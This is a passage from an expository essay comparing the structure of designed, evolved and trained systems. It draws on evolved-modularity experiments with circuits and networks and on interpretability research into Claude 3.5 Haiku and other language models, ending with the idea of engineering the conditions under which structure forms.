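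A designer can change ten parts of a machine at once. A design that would not work can also lead to one that does, whereas an animal that can't survive leaves no descendants. Drexler therefore argues that design can create some things that natural selection could never produce. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his further conclusion that a tiny machine able to copy itself would not automatically be able to evolve.

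Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies that mutations alter the genome, not the body directly. If a machine's genome contained one number for the diameter of every pipe and fitting, a single mutation could widen them all. Freitas and Merkle describe a related recommendation by the mathematician John von Neumann, that a self-copying machine store the steps for building it instead of a description of its parts. Rigid parts alone therefore don't prevent evolution, but a shared number helps only when the parts that share it need to change together.

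Two readers of Futurismic also questioned how fragile designed systems are. One pointed out that a computer often keeps working with a damaged disk. The other complained of a double standard, in which an organism is said to tolerate anything that doesn't kill it or stop it from reproducing, while a machine is expected to work perfectly. Calcott (2014) argues that debates about evolution and engineering rely too much on simple mechanical examples, and turns to modern software, where people constantly make small changes to large systems. Drexler's contrast seems to hold best for mechanisms whose parts must fit together tightly. Programmers avoid much of the problem by dividing a program into modules, so they can change one without rewriting the others.

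### Evolved networks with separate parts

Simulated evolution usually doesn't produce modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually work better. Even if a simulation starts with a modular solution, some new connection between the modules almost always improves the score, so the modules soon disappear.

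In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a way to make them appear. They evolved circuits of NAND gates with four inputs, and every 20 generations they switched between two goals:

- (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
- (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

Circuits that evolved for a single fixed goal were tangled. Circuits that evolved under alternating goals developed one module for each XOR and another that combined the two results. When the goal changed, these circuits needed only a small change to the combining module.

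This explanation works only if the environment keeps changing in a particular way, and nobody knows how many natural environments do. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested a simpler explanation in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). Connections between nerve cells take material and energy, so natural selection may favour networks with fewer or shorter connections, and modules may be a by-product.

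Clune and colleagues evolved small networks that received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each side could contain one of several target patterns, and the network had to report whether both sides did. In half of the 50-run experiments, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the rest, it also favoured networks whose connections had a lower total squared length, but this criterion applied only 25% of the time. After 25,000 generations, they measured modularity with a score, Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. They also switched the question from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse, for networks that had reached perfect performance.

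| Median result, except where marked as a share of runs | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Non-modular networks could also perform perfectly, which helps explain why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. But the high-performing networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

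Modularity probably doesn't explain all of the faster adaptation. The networks penalized for connections also had fewer of them, so evolution had fewer numbers to adjust, and both questions used the same two subproblems. Still, the experiment shows that evolved structure can be modular. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a penalty on connections also led to modules made of smaller modules. Without the penalty, these nested modules did not evolve, even when the task itself was nested in the same way.

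*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes another cause of modularity that doesn't require changing goals. In a body with many cell types, the same genes must produce different activity patterns in different places, and modules let a new pattern evolve without disrupting an old one.

### Inside a trained language model

A trained network has designed wiring but learned weights, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of Jurvetson's contrast between design and evolution. Like evolution, training proceeds by small steps from one working version to the next, but the steps are not random, and backpropagation can coordinate changes to billions of weights in a single step. Drexler's problem of the ten matching parts is therefore less serious for training than for mutation, if small changes in the right direction already help.

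Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, agrees with Jurvetson about the result. He calls the inside of current AI systems totally incomprehensible and argues that people therefore can't take a network apart, modify its components or connect what it has learned to conventional software.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likens studying such a model to biology, where evolution, a simple process, has produced intricate mechanisms. A single neuron in the model often responds to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million "features", each of which is active only occasionally and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The team could then trace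 which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check that the original model worked this way, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Erden's claim that nobody can modify a network's components is therefore too strong. But the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation is incomplete.

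Addition shows how different a trained mechanism can be from a designed one. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer. The other finds the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favour answers ending in 5. Suppose the first route narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the model can answer 95 without carrying a digit from one column to the next. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares the last-digit features to memorised multiplication tables.

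Whether a structure was designed, evolved or trained doesn't determine which method it uses. Arthur and Polak's evolved adders consist of named parts with known truth tables, so an engineer could read them much more easily than Thompson's circuit, which also evolved. Training produced the circular method in Nanda's small network but a combination of estimates and memorised digits in Claude.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model did. The method also treats the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

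Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort features into labelled groups, which researchers had previously done by hand. On questions like the one about Dallas, the language model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. This reduces the work of reading a traced mechanism, but doesn't recover anything the tracing missed.

### Are trained networks modular?

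Language models seem to use partly separate groups of neurons for different kinds of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about people. For each task, they picked the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important.

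Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Replacing the activity of one task's neurons with activity from a different version of the problem reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas. Doing the same to the language neurons caused grammatical mistakes, but the models could mostly still reason.

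Training did not penalise the models for using many neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that this kind of specialisation doesn't require the energy limits that brains face. The finding is compatible with the experiment on connection costs, because Clune's group measured where the connections were, while Han's group measured which neurons affected which tasks.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found mostly the same large components for different inputs to the same task, with a median reuse of 88.6%, but only 3.9% reuse at the level of single neurons. Two standard methods of finding the important components gave sets with an overlap of only 0.23 for the same task, where 1 would mean identical sets. This was less than the 0.56 overlap that one of the methods gave between two different tasks. A published circuit may therefore depend as much on the researcher's method as on the model.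 Han and colleagues' tests of what happens when neurons are disrupted are stronger evidence than their overlap figures alone.

Modules may also lie in combinations of neurons rather than in single neurons. Suppose u measures how strongly a network represents a number and v how strongly it represents a grammatical role. If one neuron's activity is u + v and another's is u − v, both neurons respond to both things. But adding their activities gives 2u, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2v, so the two signals are still separate. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that many apparently mixed networks are organised like this, and tests the separation by disrupting combinations of neurons. Similarly, the multiplication network's structure looked messy until someone analysed it in terms of exponents.

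### Comparing the three kinds

The table describes typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| | Designed | Evolved | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | High where designers limit how parts interact | Low in Thompson's circuit, higher where selection favours modules | Partial, and dependent on the method of analysis |
| Reuse of parts | Deliberate, through standard connections | Common within a lineage, difficult between unrelated systems | Common within a model, difficult between models |
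| Robustness | To the conditions a designer allowed for | To the conditions that occurred during selection | Mainly to conditions like those in training |
| Predictability | Often possible before construction | Mostly by testing | Average loss in advance, many abilities only by testing |

Jurvetson's contrast needs the most revision on reuse. The organisms in Lenski's experiment used many of the same instructions for several functions, and in Claude the features for adding 6 and 9 also help work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. Evolved and trained systems therefore reuse parts extensively. But it is difficult to move a part into another system, because neither evolution nor training needs to give the part a standard connection.

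His claim about robustness also needs a qualification. A brain can cope with injuries and changing temperatures because its ancestors had to, while Thompson's experiment did not reward circuits for working in a colder room. Language models tolerate heavy compression, but the Manhattan route planner shows that a network can still fail when its surroundings change. For all three kinds of system, good performance under familiar conditions is weak evidence of good performance under unfamiliar ones. If a structure is readable, an engineer can see which conditions it depends on.

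### Shaping conditions instead of parts

If evolved and trained structures depend so much on the conditions in which they form, people might do better to design those conditions. Krakauer (2019) calls this approach "emergent engineering" in an essay of the same name, published by the Santa Fe Institute. He also co-wrote the definition of emergence discussed earlier.

Krakauer says classical engineers use parts that are as close to faultless as possible and try to prevent unexpected behaviour. That approach took people to the moon, but it has worked much less well against cancer and financial instability, where the parts are cells or people that adapt. Emergent engineers would change the incentives under which such parts adapt. They would also accept that individual parts often fail, and aim for a good range of outcomes instead of a single best one.

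A vaccine works mainly by causing the immune system to build a defence. An auction lets buyers and sellers find a price that no central authority could have calculated. A brain implant works largely because the brain learns to use it. All three rely on a system that could already adapt, so they are good evidence that reusing existing structure can produce new functionality, but weaker evidence that people can create a new adaptive system this way. Training a neural network comes closer to creating one, because developers choose the architecture, data and rewards, and the internal organisation forms during training.

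The experiments show that a selection pressure need not be as complex as what it produces, so someone who can specify the pressure may still be unable to design the system. The score Thompson used to select circuits fits on one line, but he could not have designed the resulting circuit by hand. It is often much easier to recognise a good result than to construct one, as with a proof that a computer can check.

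But the objection is right that choosing the pressure can be hard. Thompson's first scoring rule failed, and Arthur and Polak's program got stuck without the right intermediate goals. A language model's loss is a short formula, but most of the specification is in the training text, which people wrote for other purposes. Developers could not have written out everything in that text as a list of rewards.

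A short rule can also leave out something important. Thompson's score did not account for temperature or differences between chips. To fix this, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. The scoring formula could stay almost the same, but he would have to decide in advance which conditions the circuit needed to work under.
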